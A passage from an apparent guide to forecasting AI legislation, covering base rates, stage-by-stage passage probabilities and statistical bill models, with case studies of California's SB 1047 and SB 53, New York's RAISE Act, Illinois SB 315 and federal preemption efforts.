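where k is the number of narrow cases that the forecaster thinks the broad rate is worth. With b at 1.7% and k at 50, the 23 proposals give 0.85 / 73, or about 1.2%. The choice of k is a judgment, but it matters little here: 20 gives 0.8% and 200 gives 1.5%. The state AI bills are numerous enough to speak for themselves, since blending their 12% with the general 30% at the same k only raises it to about 13%.

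Forecasting a veto also requires a reference class. California's Governor Newsom has vetoed roughly one in seven of the bills sent to him in recent years. A forecaster who used that rate for SB 1047, the frontier AI bill he vetoed in 2024, would have had a Brier score of about 0.74. The traders who gave a veto a 77% chance scored 0.05 on the same yes-or-no question. They had information about the bill that the average rate didn't reflect, such as who was lobbying against it. Only two frontier safety bills have reached Newsom, and he vetoed one and signed the other, which is too small a sample for the 50% veto rate to be of much use.

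### How the odds rise as a bill advances

Most bills die in committee, the small group of members who examine a bill first. A committee that approves a bill "reports" it to the full chamber. The House and the Senate must then pass the same text before it goes to the president. Tables in the Congressional Record show how many bills got through each stage in the 118th Congress.

| Stage | Bills | Share of all bills introduced | Chance of becoming law from here |
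|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 16,202 | 100% | 1.7% |
| Reported by a committee in its first chamber | 1,378 | 8.5% | 20% at most |
| Passed one chamber | 935 | 5.8% | 29% |
| Passed both chambers | 273 | 1.7% | 99% |

The figure for reported bills is an upper limit because some bills become law without being reported. For example, the Senate passed a bill to declassify information on the origin of COVID-19 on the day it was introduced. The Sunlight Foundation's *How 60,000 bills tried to become law* (2014) found the same problem when it tried to chart the paths bills take, because some go back and forth between the chambers and a few survive a veto.

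Despite these exceptions, stages are useful because they let a forecaster estimate one step at a time. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of enactment is the product of the chances of each stage, given that the bill has got through the one before:

P(law) = P(passes first chamber) × P(passes second | passed first) × P(signed | passed both)

For an average bill in the 118th Congress this is 0.058 × 0.292 × 0.985, which brings back the 1.7%.

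Suppose a Senate committee has just reported a bill that would make frontier developers disclose serious incidents. In the 118th Congress, 68 bills passed a first chamber for every 100 that a committee reported. That ratio is too high for this bill, because many of the 68 had no opponents and some skipped committee. The forecaster puts the chance of Senate passage at 40%. For the House, they start from the historical 29% and raise it to 35%, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a bill that passes the Senate will usually have some support from both parties. They put the chance of a signature at 90%. The chance that the bill becomes law is then 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.90, or about 13%.

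If the Senate then passes the bill, the first factor becomes 1 and the forecast should rise to 0.35 × 0.90, or about 32%, because the other two estimates haven't changed. A much larger jump would mean that the forecaster had learned something about the House or the president from the vote, or that their earlier numbers were wrong.

Forecasters often estimate the later stages as things look today, when they should assume the bill has passed the earlier ones. If the House seems hostile now, a forecaster might give the bill a 15% chance there and end up at about 5% overall. But the House votes only if the Senate has passed the bill, and by then the politics are probably friendlier. Splitting the path into too many steps can also make a forecast too low. Seven steps at 90% each give 48%, while seven at 80% give 21%, so being 10 points too pessimistic at every step more than halves the result.

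### Statistical models of bill passage

A base rate gives every bill in a class the same chance of becoming law. Statistical models are meant to improve on this by using the features that successful bills shared. Nay tested one on 68,863 bills from seven Congresses, predicting the outcomes in each Congress with a model trained only on earlier ones, as a real forecaster would have had to.

Nay trained one language model on bills that had become law and another on bills that had failed. He scored every sentence of a new bill with both and averaged the results into a probability that the bill would become law. Both were simple models that represent words as lists of numbers, and they were far weaker than today's chatbots. He then combined that probability with facts about the bill's context, including the number of cosponsors, the subject, the month, and whether the sponsor belonged to the majority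 party or sat on the relevant committee.

| Forecast | Brier score at introduction | Brier score with the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the chamber | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

At introduction, forecasts based only on a bill's text were no better than the base rate by this measure. The full model reduced the error by about 17% at introduction and by 40% with the latest version of each bill. Given one enacted and one failed bill chosen at random, the full model would rank the enacted one higher 85% of the time at introduction and 96% of the time with the latest version.

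The 96% is less impressive than it looks because the model was partly detecting progress that anyone following the bill could see. The text of 87% of bills never changed after introduction because those bills never advanced, and a bill with a newer version has usually already advanced. The 17% is the relevant figure for a forecast made on the day a bill is introduced.

Eidelman and colleagues extended the approach to the states. They used the text of more than a million bills and facts about the legislatures and sponsors to predict which bills would get action on the floor of the full chamber. Their models were on average 18% more accurate than state-specific baselines. Floor action is an easier target than enactment, since many bills that reach the floor still fail.

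The website 535.fyi forecasts whether bills in Congress will become law. Its *Track record* page (2026) describes a version of the chain rule with three factors: the chance that a bill reaches a floor vote, the chance that it passes if members vote, and the chance that it survives the other chamber and the president. A separate model estimates each factor. The training data cover nine past Congresses and include about 935,000 snapshots of bills and 2.4 million votes by individual members.

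In tests on five Congresses that the models had not been trained on, the final probability of enactment scored 9% to 13% better than the base rate. The improvement was 66% to 76% for predictions of how individual members would vote. Forecasting whether party leaders will schedule a vote is therefore harder than forecasting the vote itself. For example, 535.fyi's *H.R. 8466 — TRUE Accountability Act* gives a bill that had cleared committee a 23% chance of getting a House vote, a 98% chance of passing if it got one, and an 11% chance of surviving afterwards, for a combined chance of about 2%.

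The same applies to the AI–WISE Act, a modest bill on AI training material for small businesses that had already passed the House. 535.fyi's *H.R. 5784 — AI–WISE Act* (2026) gave it a 69% chance of getting at least 60 votes if it reached the Senate floor, but only a 12% chance of becoming law. In the previous Congress, 29% of all bills that passed one chamber became law.

When the site published these results in June 2026, it had not resolved any live forecasts. An improvement of around 10% also leaves plenty of room for someone who follows a bill closely to do better. The models are most useful for sorting through thousands of bills to find the few worth following closely.

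### Deadlines and the hazard rate

Most forecasting questions have a deadline, so the probability should normally fall as time passes without the event. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 20% chance of passing within twelve months and considers every month equally likely to bring it. The chance that nothing happens in twelve months is 0.80, so the chance that nothing happens in three months is

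0.80^(3/12) = 0.946

If a forecaster starts the year with a 20% forecast that a law will pass, and nine months go by without one, the forecast for the remaining three months should be about 5.4%. Leaving it at 20% amounts to becoming much more optimistic, even unintentionally.

Assuming a constant hazard helps separate the effect of time on a forecast from the effect of news. Early in 2025, Metaculus users gave a federal AI bill a 65% chance. If that forecast covered a full year at a constant hazard, the passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 20% by mid-October. The actual forecast was 1%, so the rest of the fall must have had other causes.

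One of these may have been the silence itself. Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance that congressional leaders want a bill. If they do, it has an 80% chance of passing within the year; otherwise it has none. The forecast again starts at 20%. But nine months of silence also suggest that the leaders never wanted the bill, so the forecast for the last three months drops to 3.0% instead of 5.4%.

A constant hazard describes Congress poorly, however. The National Archives list shows that President Biden had signed only 78 of the 118th Congress's 274 laws by the end of July 2024, with about five of its 24 months left. He signed 168 after the November election, including 137, half the Congress's total, between 11 December and 6 January. With two weeks left in the term, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive in the modern era* reported a total of 137 laws,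 half the final number.

The rush matters for any bill still pending late in a Congress. A bill with a 10% chance at the start of the two years would have a 2.2% chance left at the end of July in the second year if its chance of becoming law were the same every month while it was pending. It would have a 7.3% chance left if the monthly chance instead followed the dates on which Biden signed laws. The second figure is probably too high for a contested AI bill, because hardly anyone opposed most of the late laws. Of the 65 laws that Biden signed in January 2025, 38 named post offices. But Biden also signed the annual defense act and a large spending law in the last two weeks of December 2024, and a contested provision can become law as part of a bill like that.

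Counting a Congress's laws before its term ends can easily mislead. By 31 July 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced 15,190 bills and about 103 measures had become law, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) and *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). That rate of about 0.7% is less than half the previous Congress's final figure, but the current Congress was ahead of its predecessor, which had produced 78 laws by the same point in its term. Steptoe's June count of AI laws is similarly incomplete, since it also predates the busiest months.

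Bills that a Congress has not passed die when it ends, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next one. The exact deadline of a forecasting question can therefore decide the outcome. A deadline of 31 December 2024 would have excluded the 65 bills that Biden signed in the following week. A deadline of 3 January, the last day of that Congress, would still have excluded 50 of them, because a president can sign a bill after the Congress that passed it has ended.

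### When base rates mislead

Supporters of a proposal often introduce it in both chambers at once, which creates two bills, although normally at most one becomes law. Of the 42 AI proposals counted above, 16 exist as two bills. Only one proposal became law, which is 2.4% of the proposals but 1.7% of the 58 bills. The first rate is the right one for forecasting whether a policy will become law, and the second for forecasting whether a specific bill number will. Mass filings also inflate the count. One congressman introduced 521 funding bills on a single day in March 2023, and none of them advanced. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) treats them as one bill. Counting them that way here would raise the rate for that Congress by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

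Bills absorbed into larger ones are a more serious problem. Representative Don Bacon introduced 59 bills in the 118th Congress and none became law under its own number, but Volden and Wiseman found that other laws had taken in much of the text of at least 11 of them. They also mention an AI bill, Senator Joni Ernst's AI ACCORD Act. They count hundreds of absorbed bills on top of the hundreds that passed separately, and including them would raise the 1.7% to roughly 3% or more. A forecaster can also correctly predict that a policy will become law but be wrong about which bill will enact it. For example, H.R. 8038, a 2024 bill, did not become law, but the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final* records that its provisions were added to H.R. 815, which did.

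Lawmakers also sometimes replace the contents of a bill to save time. The 906-page Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, started as a short bill on housing taxes for service members. Nay's model gave the original text a 23% chance of becoming law and the final text a 60% chance. In August 2026 the Senate was using a trade bill in this way to pass temporary government funding. An AI bill that has been stuck in committee for a year may therefore be closer to becoming law than its official status suggests, because lawmakers may put its text into a bill unrelated to AI.

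Base rates are least reliable when the politics of a subject have changed. Before 2025, the main precedent for a frontier AI safety bill reaching a governor was the veto of SB 1047. A forecaster who treated that veto as typical would have wrongly expected the same result in California, New York and Illinois, which have all since enacted such laws.

The rates for individual stages can also change. In the 118th Congress, Republicans controlled the House while Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, so a bill that passed both chambers already had support from both parties. This helps explain why 99% of such bills became law. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, as Smith reported in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so from January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. The Senate's 60-vote threshold will still stop most bills that only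 one party wants, but those that get through will be more likely to be vetoed, so 99% is too high a starting point for the last stage.

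## Following a state bill from introduction to signature

Knowing how likely a bill is to become law doesn't tell a company what the law will require. Four frontier AI bills have passed both chambers of a state legislature: two in California, one in New York and one in Illinois. In California and New York, legislators or governors removed some of the strictest provisions along the way. A developer deciding whether to look for an auditor therefore needs a forecast for the audit duty as well as one for the bill:

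P(duty becomes law) = P(bill becomes law) × P(duty survives | bill becomes law)

The same news can make a bill more likely to pass and one of its provisions less likely to become law. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a bill has a 40% chance of becoming law if it keeps its audit duty and an 80% chance if its sponsors remove that duty, and that there is a 70% chance they will remove it. The bill's overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%, and the audit duty's chance is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. If the sponsors announce they have removed the duty, the forecast for the bill should rise to 80% and the forecast for the duty should fall to zero.

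### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and allowed the state to sue them for damages.

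The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May and the Assembly by 48 to 16 in late August. Supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed it. In August Wiener accepted amendments, some of them at Anthropic's request, that dropped a proposed state agency and limited the state's ability to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

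The votes were a poor guide to whether Newsom would sign the bill. He gave a better indication twelve days before the veto, when he told a technology conference that he worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. The legislature was also unlikely to override him, because an override needs 54 of the Assembly's 80 members, six more than had voted for the bill, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor for more than four decades.

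In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts to advise on how the state should regulate frontier AI. In their final report, published in June 2025, they favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside audits. They called independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare", as quoted in MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025).

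Wiener had introduced a second bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, weeks after the experts reported, he added requirements for published safety frameworks, incident reports and, starting in 2030, audits. By September he had removed the audit requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, while the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

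The July rewrite was probably the decisive step. A governor who has commissioned a report will find it awkward to veto a bill that follows it, so forecasters should have raised their odds that Newsom would sign SB 53 once Wiener adopted the experts' main recommendations. The report was less useful for forecasting the bill's details. It supported audits, but the legislature dropped them, so its recommendations are better read as the most that Newsom was likely to accept.

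Governor Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 would have misled a forecaster. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that he had criticised, and adds a second one for company revenue. Its bigger changes were to drop the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and the state's power to sue for damages or enforce a ban on risky releases. Forecasters may better predict what a governor will sign by asking which provisions a bill's opponents most want removed than by taking the veto message literally.

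### New York: two rounds of cuts

When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, he said AI developers should do four things: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The version the legislature voted on included only two of these.

The New York State Senate printed one amended version of the bill on 3 June and another on 9 June, and both chambers passed the bill on 12 June, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). The 3 June version still required annual independent audits and protected whistleblowers. The 9 June version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), omitted both provisions. Bores's office explained that existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did. MultiState reports that the audit requirement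 had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness.

An amendment that removes the most burdensome duty days before the end of a session suggests that the sponsor has counted the votes and wants to pass the bill now. RAISE passed three days after such an amendment, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. But such an amendment is weaker evidence of whether the governor will sign. Wiener had also narrowed SB 1047 shortly before its final vote, and Newsom still vetoed it. Like RAISE, the narrowed SB 1047 still banned releasing unreasonably risky models.

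Opponents of RAISE argued that it would burden startups. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary by a supporter, replied that "exactly zero" of the 9,000 startups in question would have to do anything. The bill's text supports this, since it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training frontier models. For a forecaster, though, the accuracy of the opponents' argument matters less than whether it gives the governor a reason to demand changes.

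New York's governor also has unusual control over timing. She has ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on a bill received while the legislature is in session, but by tradition lawmakers don't send her a bill (a step called presentment) until she asks for it. Governor Hochul can therefore leave a controversial bill until December. In 2023, legislators passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June, and she requested and vetoed it on 22 December.

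This makes a constant hazard rate a bad model for such a bill. Hochul was unlikely to act on RAISE during the summer or autumn, so five months without action were hardly evidence against her signing it, and a forecaster would have been wrong to lower the probability every month. The legislature delivered the bill on 9 December, which gave her until 20 December under the ten-day clock. Delivery meant that a decision was close, but forecasters couldn't infer from it which way she would decide, as the non-compete ban shows.

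MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she could replace all of its text with California's law. A governor who names a text she would accept makes some kind of law more likely, because the sponsors can always take the offer. After the threat, forecasters should have raised their odds of a signature and sharply lowered their odds that the ban on risky releases would survive. The sponsors might still have refused and ended up with no law, since Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposal as a complete rewrite and reports an initial stalemate.

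Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December under an agreement that the legislature would pass a second bill to change it. New Yorkers call these changes "chapter amendments", and Hochul has used them on roughly one in seven of the bills she receives. That rate is far too low an estimate of the chance of amendment for a bill that large technology companies want to change. The legislature has no legal duty to pass the amendments after the governor signs, but no legislature has ever broken such an agreement, so a forecaster could treat the promised text as nearly certain.

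In her signing memo, Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that she had agreed on certain clarifications, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The second bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, went much further than clarifications, repealing and replacing the whole article. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the attorney general's explicit power to seek a court order against violations, and it cut the maximum fines by 90%. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

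Legislators did win some provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, file a disclosure statement every two years, and pay for a new state office that oversees the law. The department that houses the office can write further rules.

The question "Will New York enact a ban on releasing dangerous models by the end of 2025?" should have resolved yes, although an amendment removed the ban three months later. A question meant to forecast what companies will have to do needs a later date or a reference to the amended text.

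### Illinois: the audit duty returns

Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an AI safety bill, SB 3312, on 3 February 2026. Ten senators signed on as co-sponsors between 10 April and 14 May, and the Senate repeatedly set new deadlines for the bill, but it never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the committee on assignments on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Safety Measures Act*, 2026), so a forecasting question on whether it would pass would have resolved no.

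By then a different bill with the same title had passed the Senate. SB 315 began in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory loans, but Edly-Allen used a floor amendment to replace its entire text with the AI bill (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Supporters announced the new version on 13 May. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). A forecaster who followed only bills about AI would have had about two weeks' notice. The new co-sponsors and deadlines on the other bill, which died, were an earlier sign that lawmakers were still pursuing the policy.

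The new version required annual audits, and *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) describes the objections. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, said the audits were expensive and broke with the approach the other two states shared. TechNet said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

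The sponsors could fix what Curran objected to. Amendments requested by Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the nonprofit Secure AI set out who may carry out an audit and what the report must contain, and let developers protect confidential information. They also moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. Whereas the last amendments before the vote in New York had deleted the audits, those in Illinois made them easier to accept, which should have raised the forecasts for both the bill and the audit requirement.

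OpenAI's change of position was probably just as important. It had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2026 it testified for SB 315, an Illinois bill that required audits. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that earlier in the same session OpenAI had backed a different Illinois bill, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. SB 315 neither limits that liability nor gives victims a new right to sue. With Anthropic also in favour of SB 315, the remaining opponents could no longer claim to speak for the whole industry.

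A company's support is also evidence about what a bill requires. According to the findings in New York's amended act, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that makes them continue requires little new work from them and imposes the same duty on competitors that have been less careful. A forecaster who sees a large developer endorse a bill should therefore raise the probability that it passes and lower the probability that it will force that developer to change its practices much.

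Governor Pritzker had said he would sign SB 315, so little uncertainty remained after the House vote. He signed it on 6 July 2026. Dougherty reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that Anthropic's representatives attended the ceremony. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties, including the audits, begin a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

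### Which provisions survived

The table compares the four bills as the legislatures passed them, and also shows the RAISE Act after the 2026 amendments.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | Illinois SB 315 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at risk |
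| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| State can sue for damages | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Money threshold | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Revenue over $500 million for most duties |
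| Maximum fine (first, later violations) | 10%, then 30% of the cost of training computation | $1 million each | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

(RAISE as passed also covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, if that training cost more than $5 million.)

The money rows show how much the fines shrank. For a model that cost exactly $100 million to train, SB 1047's fines would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as in the original RAISE Act. The laws now in force or due to take effect cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer, so the fine alone is unlikely to change such a company's behaviour.

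The laws fit the pattern that transparency duties pass while provisions on liability and control over releases are dropped. All three require published frameworks and incident reports. None lets the state sue for damages, requires developers to be able to shut a model down, or bans risky releases. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but a developer meets this requirement by filing a form and paying a fee, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

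Three out of three is weaker evidence for the pattern than it seems, because the cases aren't independent. New York's governor insisted on California's text, and Illinois started from the laws of both states. The bargaining over what a frontier law should contain happened mainly in California, and the other two states mostly adopted the result.

The pattern also fits governors better than legislatures. Legislators in California and New York each passed a ban on risky releases by a large margin. Newsom then vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, and Hochul negotiated the ban out of New York's RAISE Act. But after the SB 1047 veto, legislators themselves removed aud requirements from SB 53 and RAISE before either governor had to decide. Forecasters who expect these provisions to fail should therefore look for release bans to fail after the final vote and audit requirements to fail in the last weeks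 before it.

Illinois is the only state to require an annual audit, which is expensive, so it breaks the pattern on cost but not on control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes auditors check whether a developer has met the act's transparency requirements, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework. The auditors get access to unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer, which must publish their report with redactions. But they don't judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework promises and still have "a risky thing to have out in the world".

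Legislators appear to accept duties that make companies disclose or prove what they have chosen to do, while governors have so far rejected provisions that would let someone else make that choice. This version of the pattern fits all three laws, including the audits in Illinois's law. But it was fitted to these cases after the fact, so the next state's bill will be its first test.

The Illinois act includes an audit requirement that New York had deleted from RAISE, in almost the same words. Both the 3 June version of RAISE and the Illinois act require developers to annually "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Advocates evidently keep drafts of failed provisions and try them again elsewhere. A forecaster can reasonably start with the most recent state law to predict what a new bill will contain, then give some probability to provisions cut from earlier bills.

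Forecasters should take these provisions from the bills themselves, because even careful accounts get them wrong. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) states that New York initially passed an audit requirement, and Dougherty reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough. Neither the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 nor the amended act contains an audit requirement.

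### The next state

No fourth state appears to have followed Illinois by early December 2026. New York's 2026 act only rewrote its existing law. MultiState counted 46 states with legislative sessions in 2026. California and New York already had laws, so Illinois was the one state among the other 44 to pass its first, a rate of about 2%.

That rate is too low for some states and too high for others. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states that have acted. Republican votes in Illinois suggest the subject is not strictly partisan there. But Republican legislators might be less willing to introduce such a bill in a state their party controls than to vote for one that is certain to pass.

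To estimate the chance that another state will act, a forecaster can count laws instead of bills. States enacted none in 2024, two in 2025 and one in 2026, an average of one a year. If new laws arrive independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in 2027 is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. A higher figure might be justified because the existing laws make another one easier to write, but a federal law that displaced them would justify a much lower figure.

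The earlier blending formula for small reference classes can give a first estimate of the probability that a fourth law would include a given provision. If the broad rate is a neutral 50% and is weighted as two cases, the estimate is (s + 1) / (3 + 2), where s is the number of the three laws that include the provision.

| Provision | Laws that include it | Starting probability for a fourth law |
|---|---|---|
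| Published framework | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Incident reporting | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Whistleblower protection | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| Annual outside audit | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | 0 of 3 | 20% |

The first two figures should be higher, perhaps 95%, because a state that copies an existing law will almost certainly copy its core. The 20% for a release ban is probably too high, since both governors who received one got rid of it. About 5% seems more reasonable unless the governor has publicly supported a ban. The 40% for audits is the hardest figure to improve. An audit requirement can pass with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, as one did in Illinois, but the first audits there are more than a year away, and legislators elsewhere may wait to see how they go before requiring their own.

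## Forecasting federal law in the United States

Congress could impose duties on frontier developers nationwide, and it could also preempt, or displace, the laws of California, New York and Illinois. By early December 2026 it had done neither, mostly because of procedural obstacles, which a forecaster can assess one at a time.

### From committee to signature

A new bill goes to a committee, whose chair belongs to the majority party. The chair decides whether the bill gets a markup, the meeting where members amend it and vote on sending it to the full chamber. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) shows that a Democratic bill on tracking AI safety incidents went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 21 July 2026. The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, could leave it there without a vote. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a markup on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety.

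A bill that clears committee still needs time on the Senate or House floor, which is scarce. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, the bill on chatbots and age checks, in the spring of 2026. *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 4 May that the bill had not yet been scheduled for a floor vote. One contested bill can occupy the Senate for most of a week because senators must wait a day before voting to end debate, and may then debate for up to 30 more hours. By mid-September, the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

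Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so a bill needed at least seven votes from the Democratic caucus.

The two chambers must also agree on the same text, which is hard even when one party controls both. In 2025 a Republican House voted 215 to 214 for a bill that included a ban on enforcing state AI laws, and a Republican Senate removed the ban.

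Finally, the president can veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but it has overridden fewer than one in twenty since 1789. A forecaster should therefore treat a firm veto threat as nearly decisive, although presidents sometimes threaten vetoes to get better terms.

### Ways round

The Senate can pass a bill most quickly by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote if no senator objects. A single objection blocks the request, so a failed request is very weak evidence of how many senators would vote for the bill.

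A must-pass bill is one that Congress is under strong pressure to enact, such as the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. A measure attached to such a bill gets floor time and the votes of members who would have opposed it on its own. But the armed services committees usually accept a measure outside their field only if the leading Republican and Democrat on the responsible committee agree. An AI rule that falls under another committee therefore doesn't need its own floor time if it is attached to the defense bill, but it usually still needs the agreement of that committee's leaders.

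Budget reconciliation is a procedure for tax and spending bills that limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so they can pass with a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike any provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. A requirement to publish a safety framework would almost certainly fail that test, though a condition on a federal grant might pass.

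A president can also act alone by executive order, but only with powers that Congress has already granted. The reporting duty that President Biden imposed in 2023 rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies. President Trump could cancel it quickly because no statute required the reports.

### Three attempts to displace state AI laws

The House's 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have lasted ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule. The provision then needed only a simple majority, so Republicans could lose three senators and still pass it with the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

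Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium on state AI laws, with exceptions for laws like Tennessee's and for child safety. She abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That tally overstates the opposition. Once the sponsors knew they would lose, their supporters had no reason to go on record for an unpopular provision. A forecaster who took it to mean that 99 senators opposed preemption would have been surprised by how soon the idea came back.

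Preemption came up again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders considered adding it to the defense bill and Trump publicly asked Congress to do so. The bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and most Democrats opposed preemption, so insisting on it could have endangered the rest of the bill. Several Republican governors also opposed it. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that the defense bill wasn't the best place for it, and Congress left it out of the final text.

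Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and gave several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it considered onerous, and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission had to consider whether their existing powers could displace state rules.
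- Two White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress, which was to leave child safety laws and some others alone.

The order went no further because a president can't displace state law by executive order. Congress can, as can an agency that Congress has authorized to do so. The task force has to persuade judges, and the draft law has to pass Congress.

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said it took "some steps in the right direction" but lacked "significant substance" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework*, 2026).

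Preemption has failed in Congress twice, with an executive order as a partial substitute. Both times, preemption's supporters offered little or no federal regulation of frontier developers in exchange. These failures are good evidence that another moratorium on state laws without federal regulation is unlikely to pass. They are weaker evidence about deals in which developers accept federal duties and states give up some of their powers, and most of the 2026 proposals were deals of this kind.

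### Chip controls as a test of the defense bill

Export controls on AI chips are a better guide than preemption to which measures can pass as part of the defense bill. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of the bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia lobbied against the act, and the White House opposed it. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill in December but kept new limits on American investment in Chinese technology companies. The White House had accepted those limits.

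| Provision in the 2025 defense bill talks | White House | Support in Congress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state AI laws | For | Republican leaders; most Democrats against | Left out |
| Chip sales to Americans first | Against | In the Senate's version | Left out |
| Limits on investment in China | Accepted | Both parties | Became law |

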